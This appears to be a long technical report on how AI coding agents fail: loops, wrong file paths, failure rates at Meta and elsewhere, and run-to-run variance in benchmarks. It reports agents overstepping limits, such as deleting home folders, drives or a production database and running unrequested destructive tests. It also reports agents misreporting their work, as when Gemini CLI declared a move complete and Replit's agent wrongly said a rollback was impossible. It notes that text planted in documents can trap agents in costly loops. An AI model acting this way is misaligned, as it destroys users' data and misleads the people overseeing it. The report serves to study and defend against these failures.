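A missing limit is also a security risk. An outsider can exploit it without access to the code, because an agent reads prompts, documents, web pages and bug reports that other people write. Text in a document could lead the model to ask for one more search each time, or to write replies that the parser always rejects. The researchers judged from the code that 65 of the 68 loops could run up the operator's costs and tie up the model, which may make other users wait. They do not report attacks on running services.

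The cost can grow faster than the number of steps, because the harness normally sends the whole history with every call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps use 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 10,000 = 55,000 input tokens, while a hundred steps use about 5 million, or 92 times as many. Of the 68 loops, 19 could also fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. The service would then normally reject the next call, but a loop that catches such errors and tries again would keep running.

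## Wrong file paths: case reports

A single valid call with a wrong path can destroy years of work, whereas a loop wastes money. Much of what is known about the worst cases comes from reports by users who lost files or thought they had.

### How a valid path goes wrong

In Ana's first run, the relative path `config/settings.toml` failed because the harness was running in the wrong folder. An absolute path, such as `/home/ana/shop/config/settings.toml`, works from any folder. An agent can also cause this failure itself by running `cd`, which changes the current directory, the folder in which commands run. Suppose Ana's agent starts in the right folder, runs `cd config` to look around and later asks for `config/settings.toml`. The tool then looks for `/home/ana/shop/config/config/settings.toml`. The correct relative path therefore depends on whether the harness keeps one command line open for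 the whole run or starts a new one for each call, in which case the `cd` has no effect on the next call.

Models also guess paths from common conventions, such as keeping tests in a folder called `tests`, and don't always check that the paths exist. In a Hacker News discussion copied by the site frontpage, one user describes working on code in `./workspace/crate`. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying to change `./crate`, which did not exist, even after the user corrected it. OpenAI's o3 listed the folders a few times and found the right one.

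A third kind of error starts with a command that fails. In this invented example, Ana's agent wants to clear out a test folder:

```bash
cd /home/ana/shop-test
rm *.log
```

If there is no such folder, the first command prints an error and the current directory stays the same. The second command then deletes the log files in the current directory, which may be the ones Ana needs. Joining the commands with `&&` prevents this, because the second then runs only if the first succeeds. An agent that sends them as separate calls has to notice the error before sending the second, and it may not be able to. Another user in the same discussion had seen a coding tool that did not report to the model whether a command had failed.

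Variables can also change what a path means. `$HOME` stands for the user's home folder, such as `/home/ana`. Many programs keep their settings there, so developers sometimes set `HOME` to an empty temporary folder to test a program without touching their own settings. The same path, `$HOME/.config`, then refers to a different place.

The results of a wrong path are often mild. If Ana wants a report in `/home/ana/shop/output` and the agent saves it one folder higher, a test that checks `output` will fail even though the report itself is good.

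### The files that Gemini CLI lost

In July 2025 a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line, on a Windows computer. Gupta asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into "anuraag_xyz project". The agent found that it could not rename its own current directory, and tried a different approach. Readers of Gupta's account quote two of the commands:

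```text
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The two dots mean the folder one level up, so the first command should create a new folder next to the current one. The asterisk stands for all the files in the current folder but not its subfolders, which the agent then tried to move separately. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that the agent listed the old folder, saw no files and declared this stage complete. But Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent could not find the files and wrote, "I have lost your data."

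Gupta's first explanation was that `mkdir` had failed without the agent noticing, and that the moves had then overwritten the files one after another. A news report in the AI Incident Database, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), presents this explanation as fact.

Windows can overwrite files in this way, because `move` both moves files and renames them. Take three separate commands:

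```text
move a.txt ..\archive
move b.txt ..\archive
move c.txt ..\archive
```

If `archive` is a folder, all three files end up inside it. If nothing has that name, the first command turns `a.txt` into a file called `archive`. The second replaces that file with `b.txt` and the third replaces it with `c.txt`, so only the contents of `c.txt` survive. Windows normally asks before it replaces a file, but not when the command runs from a batch file (a saved list of commands). Ending the destination with a backslash prevents this, because `..\archive\` can only mean a folder and the command fails if the folder is missing.

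This is probably not what happened to Gupta's files. Gupta wrote the analysis with the help of AI and admitted to having "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line. Several readers disputed the analysis. Two wrote that a single `move *` with a missing destination stops with an error, and a third wrote that it creates the folder. Those answers conflict, but Windows doesn't overwrite anything in either case. Also, if the files had replaced each other, the last one should have survived under the new name, but it was missing.

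The last comment in the frontpage copy quotes a later GitHub reply by Gupta: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." So the files had survived in the top folder of the drive. Gupta apologised for the alarm and blamed the agent's replies and the later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude.

How the files got there is unclear. One reader suggested that `mkdir` worked, but that the harness ran its commands through a link elsewhere on the disk that pointed to the project folder. With such a link, `*` would still match the project's files, while `..` could refer to the folder that holds the link. A link directly under `C:\` would fit where Gupta found the files, but this is a guess.

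The correction has not spread as widely as the original story. The AI Incident Database's record, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* (2025), describes moves that overwrote all but one file, and Vanlightly says the agent deleted the files one by one. The case is still good evidence that an agent can report success without accurate information about where it has put someone's files, but it is no longer evidence of data loss. Much of the confusion came from treating the agent's confession as a finding, although a file search would have given more information about the disk than the agent had.

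### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

In July 2026, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), the entrepreneur Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, had wiped nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for.

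Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained the file deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". The deletions most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access, without the sandbox (which restricts what commands can touch) or the automatic review of risky actions. Sottiaux said that the model tries to redefine `HOME` as a temporary directory but "makes an honest mistake and mistakenly deletes $HOME instead."

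That statement does not give the commands, but the mistake is easy to reconstruct. Here is one way to make it, in two lines that nobody should run:

```bash
HOME=/tmp/test ./run_tests.sh
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line runs a test program with `HOME` set to a temporary folder. In a Linux or Mac shell, a value written in front of a command applies only to that command. By the second line, `$HOME` is `/home/ana` again, and `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without confirmation. A model could also set the variable properly in one call and lose the change because the harness starts a new shell for the next. In both cases, the deletion command looks right if you believe `HOME` still points to the temporary folder.

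With a name of its own for the temporary folder, the agent would have been much safer. If `"$test_dir"` loses its value, the shell replaces it with an empty text and `rm -rf ""` deletes nothing. `HOME` nearly always has a value, and it is the worst possible one to delete. (A private name is no cure-all. `rm -rf "$test_dir"/*` turns into `rm -rf /*` when the variable is empty, and that command targets the whole disk.)

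OpenAI changed both the harness and the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux first announced an updated developer message, safer permission settings for more users and extra safeguards in the harness. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a later news digest, lists an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter automatic checks on dangerous deletions, and reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported the fix on 20 August, five weeks after the statement. The instruction works only when the model follows it, so the checks are probably more dependable.

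The explanation fits Shumer's loss well, and Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects the two. The explanation does not obviously fit Lemos's loss, because a mistake about `HOME` would not normally reach a production database, and tests that wipe their database do so even when every path is correct. Sottiaux's "most commonly" allows for other causes.

### Other routes to the same accident

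Similar reports involve other models and products. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking an agent to move a project folder to another drive. The agent moved it, then tried to delete the empty original folder, which the user had not requested. The command contained nested quotation marks, and the user reports that Windows ran it on `C:\` instead of the folder. It deleted about 200 GB within minutes.

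In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing 700 GB of data while using GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. The user had asked it to delete unnecessary files only in the project folder. The first sign of trouble was a series of "permission denied" errors for files elsewhere on the drive.

Anthropic's models have also deleted the wrong directories, according to two Tom's Hardware articles. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a collision between variables.

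In several of these cases the agent was cleaning up after itself, which people tend to watch less closely than the main task. The user in the Cursor case would have lost nothing if the agent had stopped after the move.

These reports show that a short, ordinary-looking command can erase a home folder, which anyone with a spare virtual machine can confirm, but they don't show how often agents write such commands. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to an article in the AI Incident Database (2026), but that measures interest in the accident. Ten deletions would look the same on social media whether they came from ten thousand runs or ten million. Sottiaux called the incidents extremely rare, which is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without a count of runs. Presumably an even smaller share of harmless path errors is reported, since few people write a post about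 a file that turned up in the wrong folder.

### Absolute paths and checks

The simplest protection against mistakes about the current directory is a tool that accepts only absolute paths. With this rule, Ana's editing tool would have rejected `config/settings.toml` before looking for it and requested the full path, which the model could work out from her instructions. An earlier `cd` would no longer matter. The rule has almost no downside for tools that read and edit files.

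Requiring absolute paths in the editing tool would have done little to prevent the deletions. The shell expands `$HOME` to an absolute path, and `C:\` is already one. The rule also doesn't apply to the command line, where an agent with full access can enter any command. And a model can guess an absolute path, such as `/home/ana/projects/shop`, as easily as a relative one.

Checking that a path exists catches that guess, but not a path to the wrong project. RepairAgent's automatic replacement of missing paths has the same weakness. The check is useless for deletion, because the real home folder exists and the temporary one may not. When an agent moves or saves a file, an existing file at the destination should cause concern, because the agent may be about to overwrite it.

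Reading back after writing would have helped Gupta if the agent had read the right place. The news report on the case faults Gemini CLI for never confirming that `mkdir` had worked. As Vanlightly describes, the agent did check the old folder, but that folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived, gone to the wrong place or been destroyed. A useful check would count the files before the move and again at the destination. A harness that lets an agent write where it can't read makes this kind of check impossible, and that may have happened here. The agent wrote that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project directory, yet its `move` command had evidently operated outside it.

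Reading back the result doesn't help after a deletion, so the check has to come first. The harness is better placed than the model to do it, because it can look up the current value of `$HOME` and prompt the user with "Delete /home/ana and everything in it?" A prompt that shows only `rm -rf "$HOME"` is much easier to approve by mistake.

### Sandboxes and backups

A sandbox works even if no one notices the mistake. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes a mode that lets the agent write only to the current directory and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. The project's `.git` folder, which holds the code's saved history, stays read-only.

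If Ana's agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in that mode, with `/home/ana/shop` as the current directory, the command deletes the files in `shop`, which the agent is allowed to change. The sandbox blocks it from deleting her photos and her other projects. She can restore whatever she had committed to Git, but not today's uncommitted changes. If she had started Codex in `/home/ana`, the whole home folder would have been writable.

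Vaughan found that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened with full access, and none happened in the sandbox or in modes that ask for approval. This is weak evidence by itself because we don't know how many people use each mode, but the pattern is unsurprising given how a sandbox works. However, some legitimate tasks need wider access than a sandbox allows. Gupta's request was one of them, because the new folder was to be outside the project. A strict sandbox would have blocked the `mkdir`, which would have been inconvenient but clearer than files ending up in an unexpected place.

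Backups help undo damage that the sandbox doesn't prevent. Vanlightly recommends techniques from databases, such as logging each operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, and storing read-only backups. One user in the Gemini CLI discussion had told Claude to commit its work after every command. When Claude deleted a source file by mistake, it restored the file by undoing the last step. Files that aren't under version control need a copy that the agent has no permission to delete, because a command that erases a home folder also erases any backup stored inside it.

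Vanlightly also doubts that an agent that is wrong about what is on the disk should attempt the repair. In another July 2025 incident, an agent made by Replit deleted businessman Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

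## Failure rates measured in daily use

A company that runs an agent for its own staff can count every run, including those that nobody would report. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta for a coding agent that thousands of developers use in VS Code.

### How Meta counted failures

Developers could click "Like" or "Dislike" on the agent's work. The researchers read hundreds of disliked trajectories and sorted the problems into categories. Because disliked trajectories are a biased sample, the researchers then set out to measure the same problems in ordinary traffic. They gave language models the categories, with examples from users' complaints, and had them label each trajectory. Claude Sonnet 4 did this best. The researchers then applied the method to about 42,800 randomly chosen trajectories from five consecutive weeks.

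| Category | What the agent does | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | Ignores or only partly carries out what the user wanted | 15.95% |
| Tool call failure | Keeps making bad calls, or ignores failed ones, without correcting itself | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | Edits things the user did not mention | 6.62% |
| Loop | Repeats similar calls, edits or reasoning with little progress | 5.21% |
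| Any of these | | 29.2% |

The tool category counts only some errors. It would have included the repeated calls Ana's agent made with the wrong path, but not the missing brace, which the agent fixed in the next step. Single failed calls are much more common. In a later trial at Meta, 5.29% of all tool calls failed when the agent had no extra help. If such failures were independent, about two thirds of runs with 20 calls would contain at least one. The 14% figure therefore mostly measures how often agents fail to recover.

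The loop category has a different problem, because some repetition is just waiting. *RECEIPT* (2026) analysed 91,469 tool calls from the coding agents of six developers. Only 108 contained a timeout marker, and many of those were polling loops, in which an agent repeatedly checks whether a job has finished. The agents also ran 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still alive. Meta's definition treats three similar calls in a row as a warning sign, so its classifier may have counted some agents as stuck when they were only waiting.

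Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80%, meaning that at least four in five flagged runs had to be real cases. They give no figure for recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds. The true rate depends on both:

```text
true share = flagged share × precision / recall
```

With 80% precision, the true share of runs with tool call failures would be 11% if the classifier found every case and 22% if it found half. The figures are accurate enough to show that these problems are common at Meta, but not to the decimal place.

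### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

The researchers also compared two models that Meta's developers used.

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.55% | 5.2% |
| Loop | 2.18% | 3.59% |
| Tool call failure | 10.99% | 11.08% |

Opus followed instructions better but looped about 65% more often. The tiny difference in tool call failures could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant.

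Developers may save the larger model for harder jobs, and long, difficult runs offer more chances to get stuck, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether better models loop less. Meta would have to assign models to incoming tasks at random to separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

The harness may also suit one model better than another. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe this problem at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. OpenAI's models learned to edit files with patches, and Anthropic's learned to edit by replacing text. Each can use the other's format but makes more mistakes with it. A newer model can also do worse than an older one with a particular tool. In *Better Models*, Willison (2026) relays the programmer Armin Ronacher's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to one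 editing tool's arguments, which older Claude models did not do.

### A 15-day trial

Wink is a program that tries to correct an agent when it goes wrong. Every few steps, a second model checks the record of the run in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. If the second model detects one of the problems, it writes advice, which the harness adds to the agent's conversation without showing the user. In one run, the agent called the command line with the wrong arguments. The advice was to run a setup script before the tests, and the next attempt worked.

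For 15 days, Meta switched Wink on for a random half of live traffic.

| Outcome | Change with Wink | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | From 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative fall of 4.2% | Yes |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | Yes |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% | Yes |
| Running time per session | −4.3% | No |

The random split makes this much stronger evidence than the comparison of models, since both halves should have received similar work. But the effects are small. Wink prevented about one failed call in every 450. That average includes sessions where Wink never intervened, so the effect was presumably larger in sessions with problems. The token count may also leave out the tokens the second model read, which could cancel some or all of the saving.

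In a separate experiment, Wink found misbehaviour in 18.61% of checks on runs where it gave no advice, compared with 15.14% where it did. Nanda and colleagues calculate that chance would produce such a gap only about three times in 100,000. That figure is too low, because they treat about 8,000 checks as independent when they came from only 1,470 runs. The real probability lies between theirs and about 8%, which would apply in the worst case, where every check of a run gave the same result.

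### Why a 90% recovery rate is not a 90% success rate

During the trial, Wink intervened in 10,554 trajectories. The agent recovered in 90.9% of those with one intervention and 79.1% of those with several. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the rates were 94.3% and 73.8%.

The way the runs were grouped inflates the first figure. If the first advice fails, Wink is likely to intervene again, which moves the run into the other group. Across both groups, the recovery rate was 84.9%.

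Some of these agents would have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues mention cases in which the agent had already corrected itself by the time the advice arrived, but the recovery figures have no comparison group of runs that ran into trouble and received no advice.

Another language model judged whether the agent had recovered, based on the run up to the intervention and the next 15 steps. To count as recovered, the agent had to be past the problem and making clear progress. When the researchers checked "tens of trajectories" by hand, the judge's precision was 85.71%, so about one in seven of its "recovered" labels was wrong. This estimate is uncertain because the sample was small. If the check covered 35 such labels, for example, the true precision could be anywhere from about 71% to 94%.

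Even in a real recovery, the agent only stopped misbehaving in that way. The trial did not measure whether it then completed the task correctly. In Yang and colleagues' test of reminders, agents behaved better, but the number of bugs they fixed barely changed.

In a sample of the failed recoveries, the agent ignored the advice in 37% of cases. In 19%, the cause was a fault in the editor, a tool or similar infrastructure, which no advice to the model could fix.

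### What developers complain about

The rate of tool errors is much lower in public logs. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They had GPT-5.4 find every point where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then run a second pass to remove claims that the conversation did not support. Of the 16,118 episodes that remained, 2.87% involved malformed commands, wrong paths or similar operating errors, about one for every 44 sessions.

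At Meta, one run in seven had a tool call failure. The two results are compatible, since developers rarely complain about errors that they don't notice or that cause them no trouble. Meta's agent also had access to more than a thousand internal tools, so it had more ways to go wrong. Developers in the public logs complained most often that the agent had broken an explicit rule (38%), misread what they wanted (27%) or misreported its own work (23%). An episode could have more than one label.

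Agents corrected operational errors more often than other problems. In the cases where the log showed how such an error ended, the agent had fixed it without prompting about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for problems of all kinds. (Tang and colleagues present the 20% as a share of all operational errors, but their totals allow it only for the resolved ones.)

These errors also tended to recur. When two neighbouring sessions on the same project both had some problem, the second was about four times as likely as usual to have an operational error if the first had one. This suggests a lasting cause in the setup. For instance, a user who always starts the harness from the wrong folder will see the same failure every day, whichever model they use.

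The overall rate of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better models may explain part of the fall, but people also moved towards command-line agents. Sessions with those agents had 0.05 problems per message, compared with 0.13 in editors, so the move could also explain part of the fall.

### How much the definition matters

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. Claude Code users interrupted or pushed back against the agent on 50.2% of their prompts. Tang and colleagues took many of their command-line sessions from an earlier release of the same collection, but found a problem in only about one message in 20. Different definitions probably explain most of this tenfold difference. Baumann and colleagues counted every correction, rejection and report of a failure,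 while Tang and colleagues grouped related messages into one episode and discarded almost half of their candidates for lack of evidence.

Users push back on agents during normal work as well as when something has failed. A model rated the sessions in SWE-chat from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. In the 50 worst sessions, the most common problems were that users stopped the agent before it had produced anything useful and that the agent did work unrelated to the request.

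Interruptions are a poor measure for a similar reason. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also approve more actions automatically, so they step in during the work instead of before it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". This category would include both loops and delays from a slow server. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the conversations.

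Cursor has published the most favourable figure. Heule and Katz write that a focused effort brought all tool calls to "at least 2 or often 3 9s of reliability", which means at least 99% and often 99.9%. Meta's failure rate of about 5% is at least five times Cursor's. But Cursor sells its agent. Its engineers also distinguish unknown errors, which they always treat as bugs in the harness, from expected ones, such as a model trying to read a missing file. It is unclear whether the reliability figure includes both kinds.

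At the other extreme, *Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports that 75 of 153 Claude Code logs (49%) from a workshop for data curators contained some kind of failure. These percentages are not interchangeable, because they come from different users, tasks and failure categories.

### What builders report

Most companies publish no logs, so surveys and interviews are the main source on agents outside programming. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected 306 survey responses between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. They focused on the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use. The survey's 47 questions, all optional, covered why people build agents, how they build and test them, and what obstacles they face.

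When asked about their main challenge, 38% of builders chose "core technical performance", which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. These answers show that builders worry about reliability, but not how often their agents fail. Many teams would struggle to provide a failure rate, since 15 of the 20 interviewed had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers.

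To cope, builders limit how long agents run without human intervention. Of 60 systems, 68% ran for no more than about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Such designs hide some of the model's weaknesses. An agent that must stop after five steps can't repeat a call nine times, so if a deployed system has few long loops, the step limit may explain that more than the model does.

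The 68% comes from only 60 answers, so the true figure could be from about 56% to 79% even if the sample were random. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues found respondents through Berkeley events, an industry meetup and professional networks. They also selected systems that had already reached users, which excludes teams whose agents were too unreliable to release.

Later studies found similar caution. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) covers 12 companies, of which seven used agents in production only as assistants and four gave them bounded tasks with checks on the output. None reported either of the two highest levels of autonomy. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), by Lee, He and colleagues, 19 of 35 developers at IBM raised concerns about inaccuracy and eight about the difficulty of reproducing an agent's behaviour. The developers often responded by reducing the agent's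 freedom, which also made it less useful. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), by Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 18 of the 20 builders of programming agents interviewed said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether the output was good.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the program

Developers have removed some limits on agents as models improved. Cursor's first agent, in late 2024, capped the number of tool calls per turn, and Heule and Katz list this cap among the guardrails that are "mostly long gone". Where a limit is still needed, stating it in the prompt is often not enough. Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 builders, and 80.8% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls.

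*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) provides a small comparison of two similar systems in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. In one system, the limit of 30 iterations appeared only in the prompt, and the writing agent often exceeded it, once reaching 67. The other system enforced its limit in the program and never exceeded it.

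*MuninAI* (2026) first tried to control its research assistant's tool use with instructions. A prompt encouraging more thorough research raised the median number of calls per question from 10.5 to 20.5 without improving accuracy. A counter in the program, set to 30 calls, cut the maximum from 43 to 31. The score for how well the sources supported the answers changed no more than it would by chance, so the extra calls apparently added little.

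## Repeated runs and different servers: can a result be reproduced?

Ana's agent failed, then succeeded after she reworded one sentence. It might have succeeded without the rewording, because an agent's results vary even when the user changes nothing. They can also vary between two companies that run the same model. Many of the scores in earlier sections come from a single run per task on a single service, so their reliability depends on how large this variation is.

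### What can change when nothing seems to

Sampling is the most obvious source of differences between runs, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time.

In practice it often isn't. Computers round numbers, and the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of addition:

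```text
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded result. If two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can decide which one the decoder picks. Woo and colleagues avoided the problem with an inference engine that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, so the same request always gives the same tokens. They could therefore attribute any difference between two conditions to the prompts, but their method can't show how much results vary under ordinary sampling.

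The prompt may also change without anyone editing it. Llama chat templates insert a date into the prompt, which Woo and colleagues set to a fixed value before taking their measurements.

Providers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Using a dated version helps, but it doesn't guarantee exactly the same score. The Microsoft study *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested dated versions of four OpenAI models on 164 short programming problems at temperature 0. The scores differed from the published ones by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

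A repeated request may not produce a fresh answer. In another test on these problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the same program in all five attempts on 122 of the 164 problems, while none of the OpenAI models tested did so on more than 16. If a cache returned stored answers, for example, the five attempts would count as only one independent attempt. Li and colleagues could not confirm the settings used for the Claude runs.

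Outside the model, websites change, and benchmark makers correct faulty tasks. Two reports may also name the same model but use different harnesses, a difference that can matter more than everything else on this list.

### How far a score moves between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent setups ten times each on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The setups combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. The gap in score between the best and worst of a setup's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

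A typical run is closer to the average than this range suggests, because the range depends only on the highest and lowest runs. The standard deviation is more informative, and its median was 1.5 points. With that much noise, two equally good agents that run once each will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. If a developer runs an agent ten times and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 2.3 points above the agent's average.

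A standard formula gives the number of runs that each agent needs. Here s is the standard deviation, d is the true difference between the agents, and the aim is an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level:

```text
runs per agent ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²
```

With s at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, which matches Bjarnason and colleagues' published figures. A 5-point difference takes only 2. Small improvements from a single run are therefore weak evidence, while large ones usually hold up when the runs are repeated.

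Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable, and it could make them much lower. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of 1 point at both temperatures. The lower temperature only delayed the point at which two runs diverged, moving the median position of the first differing token from the 5th to the 56th, still within the first 1% of the run.

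In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same Django issue wrote identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file whose path it had assumed, and the second searched the whole folder. The assumed path was right, but the first run inserted its code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, while the second solved the issue. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a small difference that cascades into a failure. Their explanation is plausible, but nearly all pairs of runs diverge this early, including pairs with the same outcome, so early divergence alone can't explain why a particular run fails.

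The choice of harness affected the results far more than chance differences between runs did. At the same temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues in the simpler harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, so a reader who knew only the model and the benchmark could misjudge the score by almost 29 points.

Averages also hide differences between runs on the same task. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times, it solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, but 32.7% of them at least once across the six runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, describes three runs of one long task. One earned no points, one stalled after the first application, and one earned 19 of 28 points.

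### Solving a task every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem. In this benchmark, agents handle requests from customers of a shop or an airline while following a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. The score depends mainly on whether the final database matches the one correct result. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but only about 25% of them in all eight attempts (pass^8).

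If all the tasks had been equally hard, GPT-4o would have solved only about 2% of them in all eight attempts (0.61^8), so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes. The database and the customer's instructions were the same in every attempt, so the variation came from what the agent and the simulated customer wrote, and a failure could begin with either one.

Scores on τ-bench should also be reported with the benchmark version, because researchers later found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected retail and airline tasks.

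Li and colleagues' benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, takes the same approach further. It has 507 invented workflows in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times, starting from the same database each time. The table shows results for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Average success | Workflows solved at least once | Workflows solved all 20 times |
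|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but the number of workflows solved on every attempt was nearly twice as high for Opus 5. GPT-5.4's result varied between attempts on 334 workflows, compared with 160 for Opus 5. Opus 5 is the better choice for an agent that works unattended, while GPT-5.4 would do better where something can check each attempt and start another if it fails.

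GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than either, but it mostly failed the same workflows every time. Consistent failures are easier to find before release than failures that occur in one run out of ten.

(For most models, Li and colleagues' own pass^20 figures are higher than these counts, for example 17.6% for Kimi K3, although 68 workflows are only 13.4%. They raise each workflow's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a workflow with 19 successes still counts as 0.95^20, or 36% of a full success.)

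The simulated customer also varied here. It was supposed to give only facts from a fixed list, but two judge models flagged 6.3% of its replies in a large sample as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2, so some agents may have had a more difficult customer than others.

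Running more attempts at each workflow would do little to make the averages more precise. The 95% interval for Opus 5 is 62.8% to 70.2%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from which workflows were chosen, so narrowing it much would require testing more workflows.

Results were much more consistent on short tasks. On the 164 programming problems, Opus 5 averaged 95.2% and solved 94.5% in all five attempts. The contrast suggests that long tasks cause most of the inconsistency, although scores this close to the maximum leave little room for variation, and five successes are easier to achieve than 20.

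### Valid calls that leave the wrong data

In one of the insurance workflows, a customer asks for more time to pay an overdue $210 bill. The agent confirms her identity and looks up her payment history, which shows two extensions within 12 months, the maximum for a customer of her status. The agent notes "2 prior arrangements" in a support ticket, grants a third extension anyway and closes the ticket. Every call fits its schema, no tool returns an error, and the customer receives a friendly confirmation.

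This run would pass a check of its calls, and it would also pass a check of its final message made without knowledge of the policy. Li and colleagues compared the database at the end of each run with the correct one, then tested how many failures a weaker check would have missed. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 failed. In 80.9% of the failures, the agent had changed some data and ended the conversation normally. In 67.2%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error.

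The totals, unlike these shares, allow an estimate of how far to trust a run that looks complete. Of the failed runs, 64,586 looked complete, meaning they had changed data and ended normally, while 41,827 runs succeeded. At least 61% of the runs that looked complete had therefore left the database wrong, a minimum that assumes every successful run also looked complete. The 12 models together succeeded only about a third of the time, so the figure would be lower for the best of them.

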